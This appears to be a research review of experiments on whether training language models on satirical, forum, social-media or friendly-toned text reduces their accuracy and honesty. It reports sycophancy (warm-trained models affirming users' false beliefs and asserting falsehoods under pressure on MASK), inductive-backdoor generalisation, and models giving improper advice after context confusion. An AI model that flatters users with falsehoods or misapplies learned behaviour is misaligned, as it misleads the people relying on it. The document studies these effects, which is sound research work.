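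Just before the model answered, probes could read both the true and the false result from its internal state, whichever speaker it was imitating. They recovered the true result 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, far more often than they recovered the result of an unrelated operator. The model had apparently computed both results before selecting one. If large models do the same with a satirical voice, changing the voice should restore the right answer, as the definition of standard shift requires.

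The arithmetic experiment varied truthfulness but left out style. A symbol identified each speaker, so the model never had to infer who was speaking from the way the text was written. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they don't know which features real models use to group truthful sources. If models rely mainly on agreement about facts, a satirical tone may have little effect on accuracy, but if they rely mainly on formality, a forum voice could lower accuracy even when the forum's users are careful.

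### From bird names to the nineteenth century

Later experiments show how much a model can infer about a speaker from a narrow clue. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. One explanation, based on the source formula, is that someone who uses those names is most likely a writer of that period, who would also hold its views on technology.

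In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect with more controls. They collected about 20,000 questions whose answers changed several times between 2000 and 2023. They then fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model on 5,000 answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning a date. On different questions, its score for matching the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. As a control, they trained the model on answers from randomly chosen years, and it did not shift towards recent answers, so the format of the training can't explain the higher score.

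Both experiments support the idea that a model infers an unstated fact about the speaker and applies it elsewhere. The bird-name experiment is closer to register than the one with true and false answers, because bird names are a matter of wording. But the model inferred a date from those names, and a careful naturalist in 1840 would have used them too, so neither result shows a model concluding that a speaker is careless with the truth.

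### When the voice itself changes

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came closer to varying style alone. They fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each on a different version of 100 answers about food safety. One version was scientific, one was meant to keep the same accurate content in the voice of a polished wellness magazine, and one was pseudoscience. They gave each model 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 1 how firmly the replies challenged the delusion or plan.

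| Model | Pushback |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Scientific voice | 0.82 |
| Wellness voice, accurate content | 0.58 |
| Pseudoscience | 0.10 |

A persona account predicts this ordering. Wellness magazines often appear alongside dubious health claims, so their voice could suggest a credulous speaker even when every sentence is accurate. When a user said that a 5G mast was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the idea. The wellness model offered sympathy and called the wish to take "decisive action" understandable.

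There are several reasons to be cautious. The rewriting changed the content as well as the voice. In one published pair of answers, the wellness version omits the scientific version's point that *Listeria* bacteria can still multiply in a refrigerator. The grader may also have scored tone rather than belief. On a separate credulity scale, the wellness model's score moved 0.27 on control questions about harmless matters such as jigsaw puzzles, slightly more than the 0.24 it moved on science questions. A drop of this size on pushback evidently doesn't require a disreputable voice either, since a model that Graham and colleagues trained on 62 sober business answers with a free-market slant scored 0.51, lower than the wellness model.

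Their economics experiments control for content more carefully. They trained models on right-leaning or left-leaning economics answers in academic prose, and on versions rewritten in ordinary chatbot language with instructions to keep every argument. Both versions shifted the models' views on unrelated topics in the same direction, but the chatbot version shifted them less. The voice appears to have changed how far a model generalized from the same arguments. When they used a system prompt to make the original model play an economist, its tone changed strongly but its views changed less coherently, so a model can adopt a voice without fully adopting the outlook that goes with it.

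### Evidence against the account

Some models seem to ignore the stylistic signs of reliability that the account relies on. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage's answer they gave. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect, or even made a passage less convincing. Adding a line saying that the passage was about the question made it considerably more convincing. The models were from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and were choosing between other people's texts. A model might still be affected by the voice it writes in, but the result makes it harder to assume that models link a sober style with truth.

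Newer models respond to voice, though not always as a sign of reliability. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people and models rated the credibility of vague, spiritual-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist as more credible. In ten of twelve combinations of model and question format, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, and they rated him much lower when he used the vocabulary of physics, although those statements were just as empty. They were rating how well the words suited the speaker. A model that works this way might rate a false headline as fitting for a satirical newspaper without inferring anything about how that newspaper would answer a factual question.

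A model might also answer a question in an odd voice less accurately simply because the voice is unfamiliar, whatever it implies about the speaker. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether a model's internal separation of true from false statements weakens as the statements look less like its training text, and concluded that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to that text. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a rare but scrupulous style, such as that of a Victorian legal textbook, should lower accuracy more than the style of a popular internet forum. If the model is instead inferring the speaker's reliability, the forum style should lower accuracy more, at least where the forums in the training text were less accurate.

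## Fine-tuning on forum, social-media and satirical text

The most direct way to find out whether a model picks up a register's standards of truth is to train it on that register and then test it. Researchers and hobbyists have done this with forum posts and posts from X (formerly Twitter). Most of their models got worse at answering questions, but few of the experiments can separate the effect of the register from the effect of further training on any text.

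### Posts by AI agents and by Reddit users

Moltbook is a Reddit-like website where AI agents write nearly all the posts and comments. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected about 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days, in January and February 2026. To see how such text might affect later models, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized chat model from Alibaba, on the titles and text of the posts. They fine-tuned other copies on the same number of Reddit posts. For each kind of text, they trained three versions of the model, from light training (one pass through the posts) to heavy training (three passes, with more adjustable parameters).

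The original model chose the true answer to 36.6% of the TruthfulQA questions under MC1, the multiple-choice scoring. The fine-tuned models did much worse.

| Training text | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook posts | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit posts | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives 22.6% as the score for random guessing. On 817 questions, guessing would score between roughly 19.7% and 25.5% about 95% of the time, and five of the six models fall in that range. These five lost the original model's ability to beat chance on this test. The sixth, the heavily trained Moltbook model, got 153 questions right, compared with about 185 expected from guessing, so it seems to have chosen the misconceptions slightly more often than a guesser would.

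Brach and colleagues conclude that AI-written posts are about as harmful as human ones, and the scores support this. They also describe the loss of accuracy as a general effect of fine-tuning on social media, but the scores can't establish that. The team never trained a copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text, such as encyclopedia entries or business letters, so the whole drop could come from damage that fine-tuning on any text would cause.

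Further training on raw posts, which are not answers to anything, may undo some of the fine-tuning that taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer users' questions. This likely form of general damage has little to do with forums. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions can help on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues note that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, did better than the original GPT-3 when writing answers. Brach and colleagues tested their models straight after training on the posts, without first retraining them to answer questions.

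A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of neutral text matters. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to estimate how likely Llama 3 8B was to treat each of 40 simple statements as true. Before fine-tuning, the average estimate was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. This gap was still 0.88 after fine-tuning on dialogues about booking flights, and 0.89 after fine-tuning on conversations with a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on documents that presented a falsehood as fact reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the falsehood. But fine-tuning on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so text can reduce the gap without teaching falsehoods. If Brach and colleagues had added only one neutral control, the result might have depended on whether they chose flight bookings or mathematics.

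The Moltbook results also give little support to an explanation based on tone. An automatic classifier rated two thirds of the Moltbook posts as emotionally neutral and about a fifth as positive. Anger was the leading emotion in only 63 of them. Brach and colleagues contrast this with the negativity common on human social networks, although they didn't measure the tone of their Reddit sample. If that sample was typically quarrelsome, texts with quite different tones led to nearly the same scores.

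No one asked these models to answer in a forum voice and then in a plain one, which a test for standard shift requires. Brach and colleagues had another model rate written answers to open-ended questions for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values. The original model scored 93 out of 100. The score fell to 80 after medium training on Moltbook and 75 after medium training on Reddit, but it was 92.5 after heavy training on Moltbook. With margins of error as large as 17 points, these ratings are too noisy to show a trend.

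### GPT-4chan

An earlier model, trained on a far more hostile forum, seemed to show the opposite. In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racism and trolling. He also used the model to run bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts there in a few days. In the documentation, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher states that the model significantly outperforms GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

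The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, disputed that this made GPT-4chan more truthful. On the multiple-choice test, GPT-J and GPT-3 scored below chance because they preferred the common misconceptions, while GPT-4chan scored almost exactly at chance. The Gradient argued that fine-tuning had made the model forget some of the misconceptions and choose more randomly. On this account, training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score at least as much.

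GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. The Gradient suggests that the model may have received credit for irrelevant replies, and that the automatic grader may be unreliable on answers so unlike its training data.

The forum's distrust of information may also help explain GPT-4chan's TruthfulQA score. Kilcher, quoted in The Gradient, said that the model had captured the board's "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". Since TruthfulQA favours denials, that distrust could have raised the score. If so, the model really did take on the register's habits, but nobody seems to have tested GPT-4chan for this.

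Another case supports the view that high scores can mean very little. Henk717's *I broke TruthQA by accident, should it be counted in the avg?* describes a 19-million-parameter model trained from scratch on chat messages from a Discord community. The model could barely write a coherent sentence, yet it beat Llama 65B, a model more than 3,000 times its size, on a public leaderboard's version of TruthfulQA. An employee of Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replied that a model that would write garbage can still get credit if it happens to favour the right option.

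The Assistant_Pepe models of 2026, which a hobbyist fine-tuned partly on 4chan posts, are similarly informal evidence. Their reported gains are on the Uncensored General Intelligence leaderboard, which scores models on both their willingness to answer contentious questions and the accuracy of their answers. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing less often, without becoming more truthful.

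A simple explanation can reconcile the multiple-choice results of Moltbook and GPT-4chan. Qwen2.5 fell from well above chance to about chance, while GPT-J rose to about chance from below it. In both cases, fine-tuning on forum text may mainly have weakened the model's existing preferences, whether for true answers or for popular errors, and other kinds of text might have the same effect.

### Short, popular posts from X

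Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, ran a better-controlled experiment on social-media text. They took posts from a public collection of a million posts on X and defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement and length. A junk post was shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while a control post was longer than 100 tokens and had none. The second was based on content and style. GPT-4o-mini classed a post as junk if it contained, for example, clickbait, conspiracy theories or boasts about a perfect life, and as high quality if it was accurate and thoughtful. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

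They continued pretraining four small chat models on these posts, using 1.22 million tokens for each condition. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that forgetting how to follow instructions would not be mistaken for a loss of ability. After training on popular short posts, Llama 3 8B scored 30 out of 100 on a test of finding information in long texts before this fine-tuning and 72 after it.

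The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored as the share of junk in its training text increased. "Science" is the percentage of correct answers on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, when the prompt told the model to think step by step. "Long text" is the overall score on RULER, the test of finding information in long texts. The original model, after the same instruction training, scored 77.2 on "Science" and 93.9 on "Long text".

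| Share of junk | Science, engagement | Long text, engagement | Science, content and style | Long text, content and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Scores fell steadily as the share of short, popular posts in the training text rose. The other definition of junk, which covers exaggerated and unsupported claims, is more relevant to register contamination, and this kind of junk did less harm. When as little as a fifth of the training text was better posts, the model did as well as one trained only on better posts. This is mildly reassuring about small doses of sensational text, but the experiment mixed style with false content, so it doesn't show which of them caused the damage when all the training text was junk.

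Xing and colleagues used two further controls to help separate the effect of the posts from that of the training. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same number of tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on randomly chosen posts from X.

| Training text | Science | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Cleaned web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
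| Random posts from X | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

On the science questions, ordinary posts did no more damage than cleaned web pages. Short, popular posts lowered the model's score by 20 points and web pages lowered it by nearly 11, so a comparison with only the original model would have about doubled the damage attributed to the junk posts. On long texts, the posts were clearly worse than the web pages, perhaps because few posts are long enough to require the skills of handling long text. The Moltbook experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary web pages, and these results suggest that a good part of the fall there could also have come from the training itself.

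Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the same science questions, the gap between popular short posts and their control was 15 points for Llama but only about 4 for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, tested without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 57.8% to 52.7%, but Xing and colleagues report no control for that model, so general damage may account for some of the loss.

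### Skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong science answers by type of error. Most often, the junk-trained model had given an answer without showing any reasoning, despite the instruction to think step by step. This accounted for 84% of its failures in their main analysis and about 75% in a later one. It was also the most common error in the comparison models, but the junk-trained model made it more often.

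Shortness alone doesn't explain this. A model trained on posts chosen only for being short showed no reasoning steps in 30% of its failures. It answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the model trained on short, popular posts. When Xing and colleagues varied popularity and length separately, popularity had the larger effect on the science questions and length on long texts. They don't establish why popularity matters. The popular posts contained more anger and more uses of "I" than the control posts, but these are only correlations.

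The junk-trained model may have learned to write short texts and lost accuracy because it needs the intermediate steps to reach the right answer. This is a simpler explanation than a norm of assertion carried over from X, where people post without being expected to show their reasoning. The classifier attributed only 12% of the junk-trained model's failures to factual errors, against 33% for the model trained on posts that were merely short, but a model that writes no reasoning has little opportunity to make a factual error in it. Xing and colleagues did not test truthfulness, and they asked all their questions in a neutral voice, so the experiment can't show that the model had become readier to state falsehoods.

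The damage was only partly reversible. When the junk-trained model criticised and rewrote its own answers, it made more errors. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini instead, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model, though GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the missing facts and logic. Increasing the instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples helped more than further training on clean web text, but the best repaired model was still 17.3 points behind the original on the science questions and 9 points behind on long texts. If the model had only been answering in the style of a post, plain instructions or enough examples of ordinary answers might have restored more of its accuracy.

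### Proper behaviour in the wrong setting

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn behaviour appropriate to one setting and repeat it in another where it is inappropriate, which they call context confusion. Offering a satirical newspaper's headline as advice would be a similar mistake. The study is only an analogy for register contamination, because it concerns what a model recommends and its training answers had no special tone.

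For each of three subjects, researchers fine-tuned four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on about 1,000 questions with acceptable answers. They then asked the models 1,000 questions from a related setting, and another model judged how many replies were improper.

| Proper in training | Improper in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Selecting people by gender | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
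| Keeping and sharing research data | Keeping and sharing app users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Advising people on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General damage from fine-tuning can't explain the first row. Models given the same amount of fine-tuning on the data or danger examples gave improper answers to only 0.9% to 5.3% of the gender questions. The models also did about as well as before on most broader tests of safety and alignment.

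Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which made confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions as much as possible reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so shared words are only part of the cause. The models represented the two kinds of question very similarly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both representations in similar directions. Adjusting the training to make the representations less alike reduced improper answers in most cases, which supports the explanation that their similarity contributes to the confusion.

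They also found a milder version in real data. They picked 391 harmless questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. Each question asks a model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid.

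If satire works the same way, a model trained on it would go wrong mainly on questions that resemble the subjects and structure of the satirical articles, and a broad test such as TruthfulQA could miss the problem. The remedies that worked for context confusion were also specific. For privacy, adding 50 good answers about private data returned the models to their original error rates, while as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Good examples in the prompt also worked well in most cases, but a plain instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results. A developer using satire might likewise need to add serious answers to the questions the jokes parody, and would have to identify those questions in advance.

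### Satire

A literature search found no experiment that trains a model on satirical articles and then tests how truthful its answers are. Most research on satire and language models has had other aims. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020) uses language models to tell satirical news from real news. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) has models explain the jokes in 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical paper. One part of *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, checks whether existing models repeat satirical answers as fact, but it does not test the effect of training on satire.

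The results for social media may not carry over to satire. Posts on X are short and often angry, while a satirical article is usually a complete piece in orderly news prose, so training on satire should be less likely to make a model skip its reasoning. But a satirical article contains far more deliberate falsehoods than an ordinary forum thread.

The closest evidence on the effect of content alone comes from experiments with false statements in plain prose. Joshi and colleagues found that training Alpaca on false answers made it less truthful about subjects those answers never mentioned. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, one set of 40,000 documents gave bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter in cake batter. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on them, the probability that the probe assigned to the false claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47. However, those documents repeated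 the same falsehood in earnest thousands of times, while a satirical newspaper usually prints a joke once. The absurdity of satire might also help a model learn to separate jokes from ordinary facts.

A good experiment on satire would need a control set of real news stories of similar length and subject. Satirical news imitates the style of real news, so the two sets would differ mainly in whether their claims were true and how absurd they were. The comparison could also show whether a model trained on enough deadpan satire becomes less reliable when a user asks for a sober news report, because it has learned to associate that voice with jokes. Work on sarcastic or hostile voices would miss this kind of contamination.

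## Changing the tone of training answers while keeping the content

Training a model on raw forum posts exposes it to new subjects, new falsehoods and a new tone at once. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers can have a language model rewrite ordinary chatbot answers in another tone while keeping the same claims. Most experiments of this kind have used a warm tone. The results of the two largest conflict on whether warm models are less accurate because of their tone or because of the fine-tuning itself.

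### Why warmth is a fair test

Friends tell each other white lies. They praise a bad haircut and avoid contradicting someone who is upset, and most people accept this as part of being kind. Friendly talk therefore has a looser standard of truth than an encyclopedia, at least on subjects that might hurt. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) predicted that language models would have learned this connection, because warm language in human writing tends to appear alongside accommodating behaviour. A model trained to use warmer language should then become less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicts the user. This is the register contamination hypothesis applied to friendly conversation.

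Tests of a warm tone provide limited evidence about satire, because a white lie works only if the listener believes it, while a satirist expects readers to see through the joke. White lies also protect someone's feelings, so a warm model should make more errors where the truth would disappoint the user. A satirical voice has no special connection to agreeing with the user, so the errors that come with it could appear on any subject. Training a model to write like a hostile forum user might even lead it to contradict users who are right. An effect of warmth would show that a tone can bring looser standards of truth with it, but the effect of a deadpan newspaper voice could be quite different in size.

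### Training five models to sound like a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the 3,667 replies as if they came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while preserving all the facts. To check that the facts were preserved, the researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. They then fine-tuned five chat models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the warm replies for two passes.

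The models wrote free-form answers, so they could use their new tone. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, and added 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. They reworded the MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o graded each answer against the correct answer, and in a sample its grades matched those of two human raters 90% and 86% of the time.

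| Test | Rise in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After adjustment for differences between the models and tests, the estimated average rise was 7.43 points. For example, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small invited the user to explore the question together and then wrote that many people believe he escaped.

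Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. The gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In another version, the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. Across all the contexts, warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than that of the originals and were about 40% more likely to affirm the false belief, a behavior called sycophancy.

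White lies could explain the results for sad users and false beliefs. They explain the drop in accuracy on TriviaQA less well, because a wrong answer to a quiz question doesn't comfort the user. If tone caused that drop too, the model must have learned something broader, such as that friendly speakers are generally less careful. Damage from the fine-tuning would also explain the drop.

### How the average relates to "10 to 30 points"

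The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43 across all five models on questions with nothing added. The higher range fits only some combinations of model and context, which the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists. The table shows how many more points each warm model lost than its original.

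| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The loss reached 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations. Nearly all of those came from Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 32B. The largest loss was 27.5 points and the smallest was 0.25. In an announcement of the paper, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which describes the range better because it presents 30 as an upper limit.

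The finding about sadness does not hold for every model in the table. Sadness greatly increased the loss for Qwen2.5 32B and both Llama models, but Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less with sad users than on plain questions. So not every model learns from warm training to comfort sad people with falsehoods.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the warm models had lost general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models' replies were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

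As their main control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced these replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact that the warm rewriting lost should therefore be missing from the cold replies too. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, and in 79% of the comparisons they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models.

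Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training. The table compares the three methods for the two models that the preprint reports in detail. A minus sign means lower accuracy than the original model.

| Model and question | Warm training | Cold training | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, sad user with false belief | −27.5 | −0.2 | −10.3 |
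| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sad user with false belief | −10.2 | +4.2 | −3.7 |

Ordinary damage from fine-tuning doesn't easily explain the Qwen results, since cold training used the same conversations and settings and barely lowered accuracy. The warm prompt also lowered accuracy, and a prompt can't damage a model. The Llama results are less clear. Cold training improved that model by 7 points on plain questions, so much of the 12-point gap between warm and cold may come from the benefits of concise, direct replies. Cold training also changes the tone, so without a version trained on neutral replies, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to warmth.

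Warmth also seems to have changed how readily the Llama models answered. On 14,000 medical questions, the original 70B model declined 633 times, the cold version 710 times and the warm version only 50 times. The original 8B model declined 708 times and its warm version 56 times. But the warm versions of Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 32B declined slightly more of these questions than their originals. All these counts are rough, because they come from searching for phrases such as "I can't". The Llama models' drop in refusals could be a real change in standards, since a model's norm of assertion includes when it declines to answer. The drop also makes the error rates harder to compare, because Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of them (except on the disinformation test), and the original models may have declined the questions they would have got wrong.

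### The same training without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained two versions of each of three small models (about 8 billion parameters each), one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

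| Model | Test | Original | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

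Across the nine rows, the average loss was 6.3 points after training on unchanged replies and 5.9 points after training on warm replies, so warmth explains none of the loss. Without the unchanged replies as a control, a researcher comparing only the first and last columns would have blamed warmth for a loss very close to the one Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between training and testing. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests mostly ask single questions about facts or reasoning. If that is right, the damage is general, and a developer would not prevent it by choosing a different tone.

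### What warm prompts did to untrained models

Some of the strongest evidence for an effect of tone comes from the same paper. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini eight system prompts without fine-tuning either model. Some prompts called for increasing amounts of warmth, one used the close-friend instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues, and others told the model to put accuracy before warmth or to reserve warmth for emotional subjects.

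| Prompt | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 74.3 | 55.0 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Lightly friendly | 74.4 | 56.0 | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| Warm and caring | 73.7 | 53.0 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Warmth above everything | 67.7 | 51.6 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Close friend | 57.9 | 42.6 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 79.9 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 76.6 |

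A friendly manner did not lower Llama's scores, but the close-friend prompt lowered them by 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA. Mismatched training data can't explain the drop, because the experiment involved no training. GPT-4o-mini lost only one or two points on the same tests, so the larger drop may be a weakness of small models.

The close-friend prompt is by far the longest of the six in the table, and a long prompt might distract a small model whatever its content. On school mathematics problems, the prompt raised Llama's score from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues think its detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would have helped separate the effect of the tone from that of the other instructions.

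Under the close-friend prompt, GPT-4o-mini's largest drop in factual accuracy was on TriviaQA, from 73% to 62%. That test gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the reference, so a chatty answer could be correct and still get no credit. The prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects scored 75%, slightly above the minimal prompt.

### Training a different tone for each subject

Shi and colleagues also tested a compromise they call adaptive tone. The training answers are direct for factual questions and mathematics, firm when a user is wrong, professional on medicine and safety, and warm only when someone needs support. They built a second training set of 4,803 questions that resembled the tests more closely, and had GPT-4o answer each question once in an adaptive tone and once in a uniformly warm one.

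On this better-matched data, even uniform warmth did little harm to factual accuracy. Averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the three models lost about half a point. But they also ended up less warm than those trained on the warm ShareGPT replies. On a five-point scale for empathy in counselling answers, the Llama model gained only 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 from the ShareGPT replies, and Qwen3 8B dropped by 0.39. The new set also had less than a third as many examples as the ShareGPT data, so the smaller loss of accuracy could reflect less training, better-matched questions or less warmth.

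The main drawback of uniform warmth appeared on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure. Its prompts push a model to assert something false, for example by requesting a persuasive article proving the moon landing was a hoax. A grader then compares the result with the belief the model expresses when asked without pressure.

| Model | Original | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
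| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Warm training lowered honesty in all three models, and the adaptive models did better than the warm ones each time. With only 125 items, the nine-point fall for Qwen could be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point fall almost certainly isn't.

The experiment had no version with neutral answers, so the apparent change in standards may have come from the training itself rather than the tone. The ShareGPT experiment did include a neutral version. Training on unchanged replies lowered Llama's MASK score by 16 points and DeepSeek's by 26, and the warm versions of all three models scored higher than the neutral ones. The firm answers in the adaptive set may also have taught the models to reject false claims, which would change content as well as tone. And a model that writes a one-sided article when a user asks for a persuasive one may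 just be following instructions, as it would be if asked for a spoof.

Adaptive tone wasn't better on every test. On TruthfulQA, it did no better than uniform warmth with any model, and it cut Llama's score on a programming test from 43% to 32%. It also avoids the problem of making a satirical assistant both funny and correct. If the model becomes serious whenever a fact matters, its answer about kidney beans may be safe, but the user won't get the humor they wanted.

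### Weighing the two studies

The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both fine-tuned. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm training lowered its score on plain questions by a quarter of a point. Shi and colleagues found that its warm version averaged less than two points below the neutral one on the three factual tests. Both results suggest that warmth alone has little effect on this model's accuracy on plain questions. The large drops on plain questions were in Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 32B, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

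There are also reasons why the newer study could have missed an effect of tone:

- **Heavier training.** Counting repeats, its models saw about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). More general damage makes a small additional effect harder to detect.
- **Little room for the tone.** TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice tests here, so the models didn't have to write in a warm voice. Ten of the original Llama's eleven scores also match its scores under the minimal prompt. If the fine-tuned models received that prompt too, they were answering under an instruction to avoid emotional language.
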